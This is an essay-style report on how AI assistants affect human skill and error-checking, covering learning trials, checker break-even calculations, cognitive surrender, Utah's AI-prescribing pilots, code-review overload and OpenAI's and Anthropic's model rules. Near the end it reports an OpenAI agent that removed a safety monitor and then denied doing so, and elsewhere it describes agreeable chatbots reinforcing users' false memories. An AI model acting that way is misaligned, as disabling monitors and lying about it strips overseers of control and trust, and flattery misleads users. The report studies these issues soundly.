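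Developers also need to measure what people can do without the assistant, because results with it can hide weak skills. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students in a proofs course who had early access to an AI system scored significantly higher on homework than the other students. On a midterm exam without AI, they averaged 69.95 points and the others averaged 71.52, a difference that was not significant.

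In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles. Those who had used AI did worse alone than their assisted performance predicted, while those who hadn't used it did better than predicted.

### Hints instead of answers

A tutor who explains a problem can leave a student more capable than a tutor who solves it for them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues of roughly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. The trial also tested a version that gave hints prepared with teachers. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), the hints reduced the harm, but this should not be taken to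 mean that students learned more than they would have with no AI.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), which covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using them at once or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes, and by 0.32 when they compared students.

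Most of these instructors had the AI make students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before it gave an answer. But the tools also set practice questions, ran simulations and helped students find course material, and the trial was too small to show which features helped. Some of the gain may have come from instructors spending more time on their courses. The result shows that AI used by a motivated teacher can improve learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

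Rani and colleagues found that when their chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on new items afterwards. They examined 21 kinds of conversational move, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. If this one holds up, short experiments might undervalue hints such as guiding questions, because measuring only people's accuracy during a task would capture the slight drop and miss the later improvement. People tended to do worse afterwards when the chatbot had asked about their confidence, so not every kind of challenge had this benefit.

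A simpler alternative is to attach a small penalty to asking for help. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, each request revealed the correct position of one object in a puzzle and deducted a fraction of a point from the player's score. People who lost 0.1 points per request asked for help about twice as often as those who lost 0.18, although the difference could be due to chance. In the final unaided round, the group with the smaller penalty was as accurate as everyone else but took longer, about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for those who had never had AI. People who had worked on puzzles longer before asking for help improved the most, and the number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this. How much help people get may therefore matter less than whether they make a real attempt first.

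All of these designs compete with assistants that just give the answer. Most of the AI group in Liu's second trial sought the answer directly, and in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. One of Li's instructors kept rewriting a chatbot's instructions, but it still gave away the answers. Liu and colleagues doubt that Socratic tutors will be more than "band-aids" while the temptation remains. Students may accept hints because they face an exam they must take alone, but an office worker with a deadline usually has no such exam, and can switch off a study mode or open another chatbot.

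## Whether human checking stops errors from spreading

People can keep all their skills and still fail to catch an assistant's errors. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells Ruth that she can take a painkiller with her blood thinner. If she takes one tablet and never thinks about the advice again, the error doesn't spread. But she may then ask how many tablets she can take a day and get an answer that assumes the combination is safe. She may save the advice and later find it among her records. She may also pass it on to her sister, who takes the same blood thinner and won't know that the advice came from an AI.

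Other people may get the same error without meeting Ruth. A pharmacist who misremembers a drug interaction misleads the customers of one pharmacy, and someone who asks elsewhere will probably hear something different. If a million people use the same model, everyone who asks about those two drugs may get the same wrong answer. But shared errors are easier to correct, because one report can lead the developer to fix the answer for everybody. A user who catches an error does much more good if she reports it, although a fix won't reach the notes people have already saved.

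Errors also add up over a long task. Suppose an assistant works through 20 steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, meaning a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance that it gets all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.7% accurate at each step.

A checker who corrected half the errors at each step and introduced no new ones would raise the chance of a flawless result from 36% to 60%. But the 36% figure depends on the errors being independent. If they all fell in the same 5% of tasks, the other 95% would be flawless. Some mistakes also become obvious at a later step, as when a program won't run.

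### Errors that people and assistants keep alive together

Ruth could check an answer against her own memory, but the assistant may already have changed that memory. Osler imagines a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot instead of a notebook. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, the chatbot includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. If it also shows him a generated picture of himself there, he may come to remember a visit, and he can then no longer use his memory to catch the mistake.

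The error can also start with the user. Osler points out that people who remember an event together often correct each other, but a couple who share a false memory can make each other surer of it. A friend who hears something odd may ask a question or look worried. A chatbot disposed to agree does neither, and the saved conversation may later look like written proof that someone else shares the belief. Suppose Ruth half remembers her doctor saying that the painkiller was fine. She mentions this to the assistant, which agrees and explains why it would make sense. A month later she finds the conversation and takes it as confirmation, though the assistant was only agreeing with her own guess.

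Nobody knows how often this happens, but the possibility is a good reason for people to check with a source outside the conversation that neither they nor the assistant has influenced.

Professional duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch an AI's errors. Osler recounts that in April 2025 Latham & Watkins, a law firm acting for Anthropic, used Claude to format legal citations. Claude introduced errors that were discovered only in court.

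### When checking makes answers worse

A human checker can miss wrong answers and can also change right answers to wrong ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong answers and fixes 80% of those, but also flags 5% of right answers and spoils half of those. Checking then fixes 48% of wrong answers and spoils 2.5% of right ones.

| Accuracy before checking | Wrong answers fixed, per 1,000 | Right answers spoiled, per 1,000 | Accuracy after checking |
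|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 20 | 87.6% |
| 95% | 24 | 24 | 95% |
| 99% | 5 | 25 | 97% |

The same checker raises accuracy only when the assistant is right less than about 95% of the time, and lowers it when the assistant is right more often than that. If the assistant is right with probability *a*, accuracy after checking is 0.975*a* + 0.48(1 − *a*), because the final answer is correct 97.5% of the time when the assistant is right and 48% of the time when it is wrong. Friction similarly does more harm when an assistant is usually right.

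The break-even point depends on the checker, and above all on how often the checker spoils right answers, so an assistant passing 95% isn't by itself a reason to stop checking. A checker who fixed the same share of wrong answers as the one in the table, but spoiled only one right answer in 1,000, would raise accuracy from 99% to 99.4%. If Ruth checks the painkiller answer against her own memory, she may well resemble the checker in the table. A pharmacist with a database of drug interactions should do much better. As assistants improve, advocates of scrutiny therefore need to focus more on what people check answers against than on how many answers they check.

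### When a check is worth its cost

A check also takes time, and the errors it prevents may be trivial or disastrous. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *f* the chance that a check fixes a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. If a wrong answer does the same harm whether the assistant or the checker introduced it, a check is worthwhile when

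*L* × [*pf* − (1 − *p*)*s*] > *c*.

The part in brackets is the improvement in accuracy. If it is negative, the check isn't justified however high the stakes are, and higher stakes strengthen the case against it. A serious decision needs a human check only if the human fixes more answers than they spoil, or if the errors they introduce are much less harmful than the ones they remove. For example, Ruth might spoil a right answer by refusing a safe painkiller, which would lead to an uncomfortable night rather than a stay in hospital.

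Suppose she calls a pharmacist, who takes ten minutes per call, corrects 90% of wrong answers and almost never makes a right answer wrong. If the assistant's answer about the painkiller has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, she prevents one error for about every 111 calls, or 18 hours on the phone. That is worth the time if the error could cause serious bleeding. If the dose on record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, preventing one error would take about 11,000 calls, or 77 days of continuous phoning.

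A nightly call about the dose is therefore a poor use of her time, but a single call when she first saves it is much better, because it could prevent a wrong record from misleading her every evening until somebody noticed. The same reasoning applies to anything people are about to store, publish or build on.

### People with AI and AI alone

Experiments can test whether real people resemble the checker in the table. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together.

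On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Adding people when the AI was better made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

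| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are bad at it can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, so they overrule some of the good ones. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference overall.

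The experiments are dated, because all of them came out before July 2023 and AI has improved enormously since. If the pattern still holds, better models should move more tasks from the bird row to the hotel row. In the hotel row, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, which is a clear gain for someone who would otherwise have decided alone. It is a loss only if the AI could have made the decision by itself. Finding out which is better requires testing both the AI alone and people using it.

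In almost all of these experiments, a person made the final choice after getting the AI's input. People and AI can also answer separately and have their answers combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out.

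This study analyzed collected diagnoses and did not test how doctors decide whether to accept an AI's advice. It supports pooling judgments that people have formed for themselves, but forming them is harder once people can see the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing can get people to commit to an answer first, though they may still abandon it when they see the AI's.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) examine how often people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning, which they call "cognitive surrender." They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result.

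In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of the people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a confident explanation.

People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

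The last figure overstates how readily people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were ones people often give to these puzzles anyway, so some participants would have given them without it. Others may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot itself misled people.

Shaw and Nave controlled when the chatbot was right, so their figures can also be used to measure how much people's checking helped. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, they would have done better than someone who copied every answer only if the chatbot was right less than about 73% of the time. The invented checker in the earlier table, who flagged 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, was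 much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People might reject fewer right answers from a chatbot that was usually right, but they might also reject fewer wrong ones.

People caught more of the chatbot's errors when they were motivated. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without rewards or feedback. By the same calculation, their checking could have been useful with a chatbot that was right up to about 84% of the time.

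But even with rewards and feedback, these participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they did without a chatbot. Ruth has no one to tell her whether the last answer was right, so she would probably find it harder than they did to catch the chatbot's errors.

Time pressure made people less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. In the second experiment, frequent users of the chatbot solved 20.4% of the puzzles it got wrong when they had unlimited time, and 12.1% when they had 30 seconds. A reviewer with a long queue may face similar time pressure.

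Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. That could help errors spread, since people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it before repeating it.

"Surrender" is a loaded word for behaviour that is sometimes sensible. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, someone who copied every answer would have scored about 95%, roughly twice what people managed alone. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on unreliable assistants, but much weaker evidence against relying on very good ones.

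### Checks made by institutions

Ruth doesn't have to be the one who checks. An institution can employ people who know the subject and then act on what they find for every user. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had approved the pilot, run by the company Nolla Health, with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of them:

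- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and have to approve it before the patient gets it.
- For the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly. A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has escalated.

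To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, but later reviews can still stop an error from spreading. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and the same fault affects five of them. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and over three months the chance rises to 79%. The review would not have protected most of the 15 patients affected by then. But if the physician recognises the fault in one case, the company can correct it for later patients. Sampling suits faults that many cases share but does little about one-off mistakes, because nine out of ten of them are never reviewed.

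The early stages also provide less evidence than they may seem to. If 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 170. That may be good enough for acne, which the company chose partly because it is "low risk", but it would not be for blood thinners. Agreement with physicians is also a weak measure if they see the AI's prescription before choosing their own. A physician who defers to the AI, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants did, raises the agreement rate without confirming that the AI is right. Agreement would be a better test if the physicians wrote down their own prescriptions first.

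An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, drew stronger objections. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and then about 10% at random. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill calls for clinical judgment, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) was concerned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

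The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complex cases and those with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on the AI or someone else noticing that a case is difficult. The board's objection applies especially to drugs like Ruth's, because her dose may have changed since the last prescription, and a reviewer who only compared the renewal with the original would miss the change.

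Utah also checks before a pilot begins. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a process in which independent clinicians assess each proposal for patient safety, and the medical board has a working group on AI. The department's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for the acne pilot, lasts 12 months and forbids the company from disclaiming legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The company pays for much of the checking while patients suffer most of the harm from errors, so a company that could disclaim liability would have a reason to check too little.

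### More work than people can review

Institutions can run out of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. Engineers had no spending limit on AI coding tools, and by the end of the study AI had written about 90% of the changes.

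The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table shows what share of changes got each kind of review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
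| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes also grew, which the percentages don't show. For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they did more careful reviewing than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the company met the extra demand mostly with quick approvals and AI.

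A defender of seamless assistants could point out that nothing obvious went wrong. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing caught little, or the AI reviewers caught most of what people would have found. The researchers take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI. Software also has an advantage over medical advice, because developers can test it before anyone depends on it.

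Scientific journals and conferences face a similar shortage of reviewers' time. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) observes that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to treat good writing as a sign of careful work, but AI has made good writing easy to produce. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review the papers.

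AI reviewers can find real problems, but several of them provide less protection than the same number of people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. The 45 scientists who judged the reviews considered 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. The figure for a human and an AI was 5.1%, so one AI reviewer adds almost as different a view as another person would. A second or third AI adds less, and is more likely to miss the same problems as the first.

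People who have received AI reviews also seem to see them as an addition to human review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about a pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. These are opinions, and the respondents who were authors had an interest in how the reviews came out.

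He and colleagues recommend that companies plan their capacity to review code as carefully as their capacity to write it, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The rule for when to check suggests which changes people should review first. If a small change to a button's colour goes wrong, the company can fix it after a user complains, but a person needs to read a change to the code that stores patients' doses before thousands of records depend on it.

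## Who should decide how much users question

A developer that won't show Ruth an answer until she confirms she has rung a pharmacist is deciding how a stranger spends her own time, unlike a software company that decides which code changes its staff must read on paid time. With the figures used earlier, Ruth would spend about 18 hours on the phone for each error her calls prevented. Further research could refine that number, but it couldn't settle whether she should want the trade, or whether anyone may impose it on her if she doesn't.

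### Slowing people down for their own good

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own benefit and without their consent. Friction that users can't switch off is a mild case of it. The usual objection is that adults are entitled to weigh convenience against risk for themselves, and that users know better than developers what their time is worth.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill says that if a man is about to step onto a bridge you know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, you may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, you should warn him and let him decide. By that standard, an assistant may tell Ruth that its answer about the painkiller is based on thin evidence. Once she has understood this, making her wait 30 seconds every night gives her no new information, and the developer is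 overruling her. Mill meant his principle for adults, so it allows more friction in a product for children.

Defenders of friction reply that a seamless default also interferes with people. If Ruth's assistant answers instantly for five years, she may stop reading labels without ever deciding to. Nobody asked her to agree to that habit, and she might not endorse it if she thought about it. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which default is better. If every default shapes people, a questioning one does too, and someone still has to choose between them.

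Asking people afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because each design tends to produce its own supporters. Ruth may say after five years of instant answers that checking was always a waste of time, but after five years of prompts she may say that she can't imagine taking a pill without thinking about it. A case from Telakivi and colleagues shows that asking beforehand can fail too. They imagine Mari, whose borderline personality disorder is so severe that she can't make free choices. A wearable "impulse control shirt" interferes with her impulses, improving her concentration and self-control until she can. But she can't freely consent to the shirt before she wears it, and her approval afterwards is partly a result of wearing it.

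Most users are in a very different position from Mari, and researchers could at least help them make a better-informed choice by having them use each design for a month first. That still wouldn't settle whether to follow Ruth's wish to stay in practice or her wish for an answer when she is tired.

Developers will hear about too much friction sooner than too little, because people who dislike being questioned notice at once and can complain, while people who are slowly losing a skill may have nothing to complain about until they need it. This is a reason to start with a little friction and let people remove it, but it is not much of a reason to make friction permanent.

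### Patients, readers and Ruth's sister

The objection from paternalism applies only where the user bears the risk. If Ruth takes a painkiller without checking the assistant's answer, she is the one who may bleed. If she writes the newsletter for a patients' group with 200 readers, a wrong answer could harm people who never saw the assistant and never accepted its risks. Her call to the pharmacist still takes ten minutes, but it now protects her readers too. It is therefore consistent to think that Ruth may skip the call when only she is at risk, but shouldn't when her readers are.

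The same goes for doctors and lawyers. If a doctor finds a confirmation step insulting, her annoyance is only a drawback to weigh, because the step is there to protect her patients. It still has to catch errors to be worth keeping.

An assistant often can't tell whether a user will pass an answer on to someone else. Ruth's question about the painkiller looks the same whether she is asking for herself, her sister or the newsletter. A designer could add the friction when she is about to share the answer, for instance when she asks the assistant to send or publish it.

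Some friction mainly protects the developer. A general notice telling users to check important facts may do little for Ruth, but the company can point to it if she is harmed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft of the company's rules for its models, called for concise medical disclaimers. It also said that users should not rely solely on the model's response in medical, legal and financial matters, and that ChatGPT carries such a notice separately from its answers. One way to tell whom a warning serves is to check whether it contains anything specific to the answer, as "This combination can cause bleeding, and my source is three years old" does.

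### Four ways to decide

The developer could fix the amount of friction for everyone or set a default that users can change. An employer or school could choose for its own staff or students, or a law could impose a duty. The table shows how each option would probably affect a novice, an expert, and someone who can't do the task without the tool.

| | Novice | Expert | Person who depends on the tool |
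|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes the friction | Gets protection without having to know that she needs it | Repeats checks she already makes | May face a check she can't perform |
| User can change a default | Probably keeps whatever she finds | Adjusts it to the task | Can remove an impossible check, if she can find the setting |
| Employer or school chooses | Practises what the course is meant to teach | Loses time unless she can opt out | Needs someone to grant an exception |
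| Law requires it | Gets a minimum whichever product she uses | Gains a reason to insist on time for checking | Depends on whether lawmakers thought of her |

Checks imposed on every user are hardest on people who depend on the tool. Otto would have to compare his notebook with a memory he doesn't have, and Riku, the man with the emotion-detecting helmet, would have to check its readings against the impressions that mislead him. If a developer does impose a check on everyone, people should be able to pass it by consulting something outside themselves, such as a label or a pharmacist.

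A default that people can change is a limited compromise, because many people never open the settings. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 users would prefer to be questioned, 700 would not, and 80% of each group keep the default. A seamless default would leave 240 people with less questioning than they want, while a questioning default would leave 560 with more. The seamless default is therefore better unless leaving someone without the questioning they want does more than 2.3 times as much harm as questioning someone who doesn't want it. The share of people who keep the default doesn't affect that threshold, since it scales both groups equally, but it does affect how many people end up with the wrong design. A developer could reduce that number by asking everyone once, at the start and in plain words, which design they prefer.

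Asking users at the start how much they want to question the assistant works badly for novices, who don't yet know which of its answers will be wrong. Asking about their goals works better, because most people can say whether they want to learn Spanish or only order dinner in it, even though few can say how much friction they want.

Schools have the best claim to decide how much other people question an AI assistant. A pupil may want the answer tonight while her teacher wants her to learn algebra, but both wishes concern the same pupil, and the school will be judged on whether she learns. The first draft of OpenAI's rules included such a case. A developer sets up a mathematics tutor that may give hints but not solutions, and a fourteen- or fifteen-year-old tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the tutor continues with a hint. The school controls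 only its own tutor, though, and the pupil can still ask another chatbot for the solution.

An employer's claim is weaker, because employers may want speed as much as care. A firm can require its lawyers to open every case they cite, but also set targets they can't meet if they do. A legal duty would help most here. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust from confidence, which they describe as resting on outside norms, certificates and laws. A patient may know nothing about a surgeon's motives and still have confidence in the hospital. They suggest that when people can't judge someone's motives, and that person's interests may conflict with their own, the relationship should rest on guarantees rather than trust. This would apply to Ruth, who knows roughly as little about her assistant's developer as she does about a hospital's managers.

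Karnatak and colleagues want users to have what they call epistemic access, the practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. A citation alone doesn't provide it, because users must be able to tell whether the source supports the claim. Even an opponent of paternalism could accept this demand, since it requires the developer to make checking possible but lets Ruth decide whether to check. It wouldn't help people who never check, which is what worries advocates of cognitive forcing.

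### What companies gain from easy reliance

All of this assumes that whoever sets the default cares about users' interests. A company that earns money from continued use has a reason to make its assistant pleasant and effortless, and earlier experiments suggest that what people like is a poor guide to what helps them judge well. Customers also punish only the errors they notice. If an assistant gives Ruth a plainly absurd dose, she may cancel her subscription, but a plausible mistake costs the company nothing until somebody traces it. Companies therefore have more reason to remove obvious errors than subtle ones, although subtle errors are more dangerous to people who have stopped checking.

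Dependence is also good for business. Telakivi's taxi driver, who could barely find her way around without her app, would struggle to give it up if the price doubled. An assistant that holds years of someone's notes is similarly hard to leave. A company can create this dependence unintentionally by keeping whichever version of its product brings people back, since that may also be the version that is hardest to leave.

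Whether friction benefits the company depends partly on how it charges. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay by the amount of text, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), while subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans have message limits. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra message costs the company money, so it cares more about renewals than about longer conversations. When the company charges by the amount of text, longer conversations bring in more money, so it can benefit from an assistant that keeps asking follow-up questions. Ruth may be unable to tell those questions from ones that make her think.

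A company may have an incentive to please its users without acting on it. On 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its replies more concise and less flattering. A company that wanted only to please users in the short term would have had little reason to do so. The change applied to signed-out users and those on the free and Go plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro. The release note doesn't explain the difference or measure how flattering the model was before or after the update.

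Manzini and colleagues want evidence of trustworthiness at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices and governance by third parties. So far, companies have published a good deal about what they intend for the assistant's design.

### What OpenAI has chosen

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and revised it on the same day as the update on flattery. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version, which organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

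Of the four arrangements, OpenAI has mostly chosen the default that users can change. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes how this works. Each principle has one of five levels:

- Root. No instruction in a conversation can override it.
- System. OpenAI sets it to suit the product or the user's age, and neither developers nor users can change it.
- Developer. A company or school that builds on the model can change it.
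- User. The user can lift it by saying so explicitly.
- Guideline. It gives way without an explicit request if the context makes the user's wishes clear.

OpenAI says it wants to put as much as possible at the lowest level, to give users the most discretion and avoid being overprotective. Friction at that level could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If Ruth types hurriedly and seems impatient with caveats, the model may reasonably infer that she wants fewer of them, even on a night when she badly needs one. OpenAI has guarded against this for some defaults. Newsroom America reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. A designer who wanted the model to keep warning Ruth about serious harm when she seems impatient would need a similar rule for those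 warnings.

The new text of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses paternalism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should still consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, it can mention to someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This is close to Mill's advice about the risky bridge.

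Under the Spec, 日本時事新聞 reports, if a request conflicts with a skill the user has said she wants to acquire, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It shouldn't turn a request for help into a lecture she didn't want. This is a sensible way to find out whether someone wants to learn a skill or only get the task done, but it protects only people who have mentioned a goal. A new programmer who has never wondered whether she should be able to debug her own code won't get that choice.

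In one of the Spec's examples, the user has asked for friction. They once told GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now they tell it to order a lava cake. Placing the order without asking would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give it too much weight. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait before deciding.

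That seems right for a cake, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already point to, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in hard cases. In a harder case, Ruth tells her assistant in January never to discuss drug combinations until she has rung the pharmacist, however much she begs. In June the pharmacy is closed, and she is in pain and begging. If the assistant asks whether this is a deliberate exception, she will say yes, and her earlier instruction will have had no effect. If it refuses, it follows an instruction she gave without knowing about tonight. The general advice to let users decide favours her request in June, but she may have had good reasons for trying to bind herself.

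OpenAI says it doesn't let its models decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then "be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good argument against a model that refuses to help people whose goals it disapproves of. It is a weaker argument for letting users decide how much to rely on an assistant, because a company that sets the default for a vast number of people has already made a broad decision about how they will think.

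Two other changes are relevant to Ruth. The value of care covers people who use or rely on the results of GPT's work, as well as the person asking, which allows GPT to distinguish the risk to Ruth from the risk to her newsletter's readers. The rules on memory require GPT to keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred. If it did this reliably, it would be less likely to present its guess to her in June as one of her own records.

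The models don't necessarily do any of this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says they "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Only the week before, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That incident shows that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, but it isn't evidence of how ChatGPT affects people's reliance on it. Measuring that would require checking how often the model offers a choice to users who have said they want to learn, and what those users can do alone six months later.

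### Claude's constitution, study modes and Article 14

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, describes the values and character the company wants its model Claude to have. It judges dependence largely by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, in which case it is fine to just supply the code. The constitution also accepts that people can properly trust sources they can't check, such as a good encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability. Naeem and Hauser call for much the same thing, which they term epistemic integration.

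Endorsement on reflection is an attractive test, but Claude would have to estimate what Ruth would think after reflecting, and that might depend on which assistant she had been using. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals", but Ruth would need to know how often they don't.

The study modes of the main assistants leave the decision with the student. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each introduced a mode that guides people towards an answer with questions and steps. When ChatGPT's study mode launched, students could turn it off mid-conversation. This avoids paternalism, but the students who would rather have the answer are the least likely to use the mode. The best evidence that AI can improve learning came from tools that instructors built into their courses, so it doesn't show that an optional mode has the same effect.

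European law takes the opposite approach for a limited set of systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and to disregard or reverse that output. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants, mark exams and assess credit, as well as some medical devices. Most of these uses put an applicant, pupil or patient at risk rather than the operator, so the duty is hard to dismiss as paternalism. It was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and exam marking.

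Article 14 does little for Ruth, because a general assistant that answers her questions at home doesn't ordinarily count as high-risk. It may also do less than expected for the people it does cover. A recruiter can know all about automation bias and still approve the system's shortlist when rushed. A provider could meet the wording on awareness with a training slide. But an employer who wanted recruiters to disagree with the system when it was wrong would have to give them time and the applicants' files.
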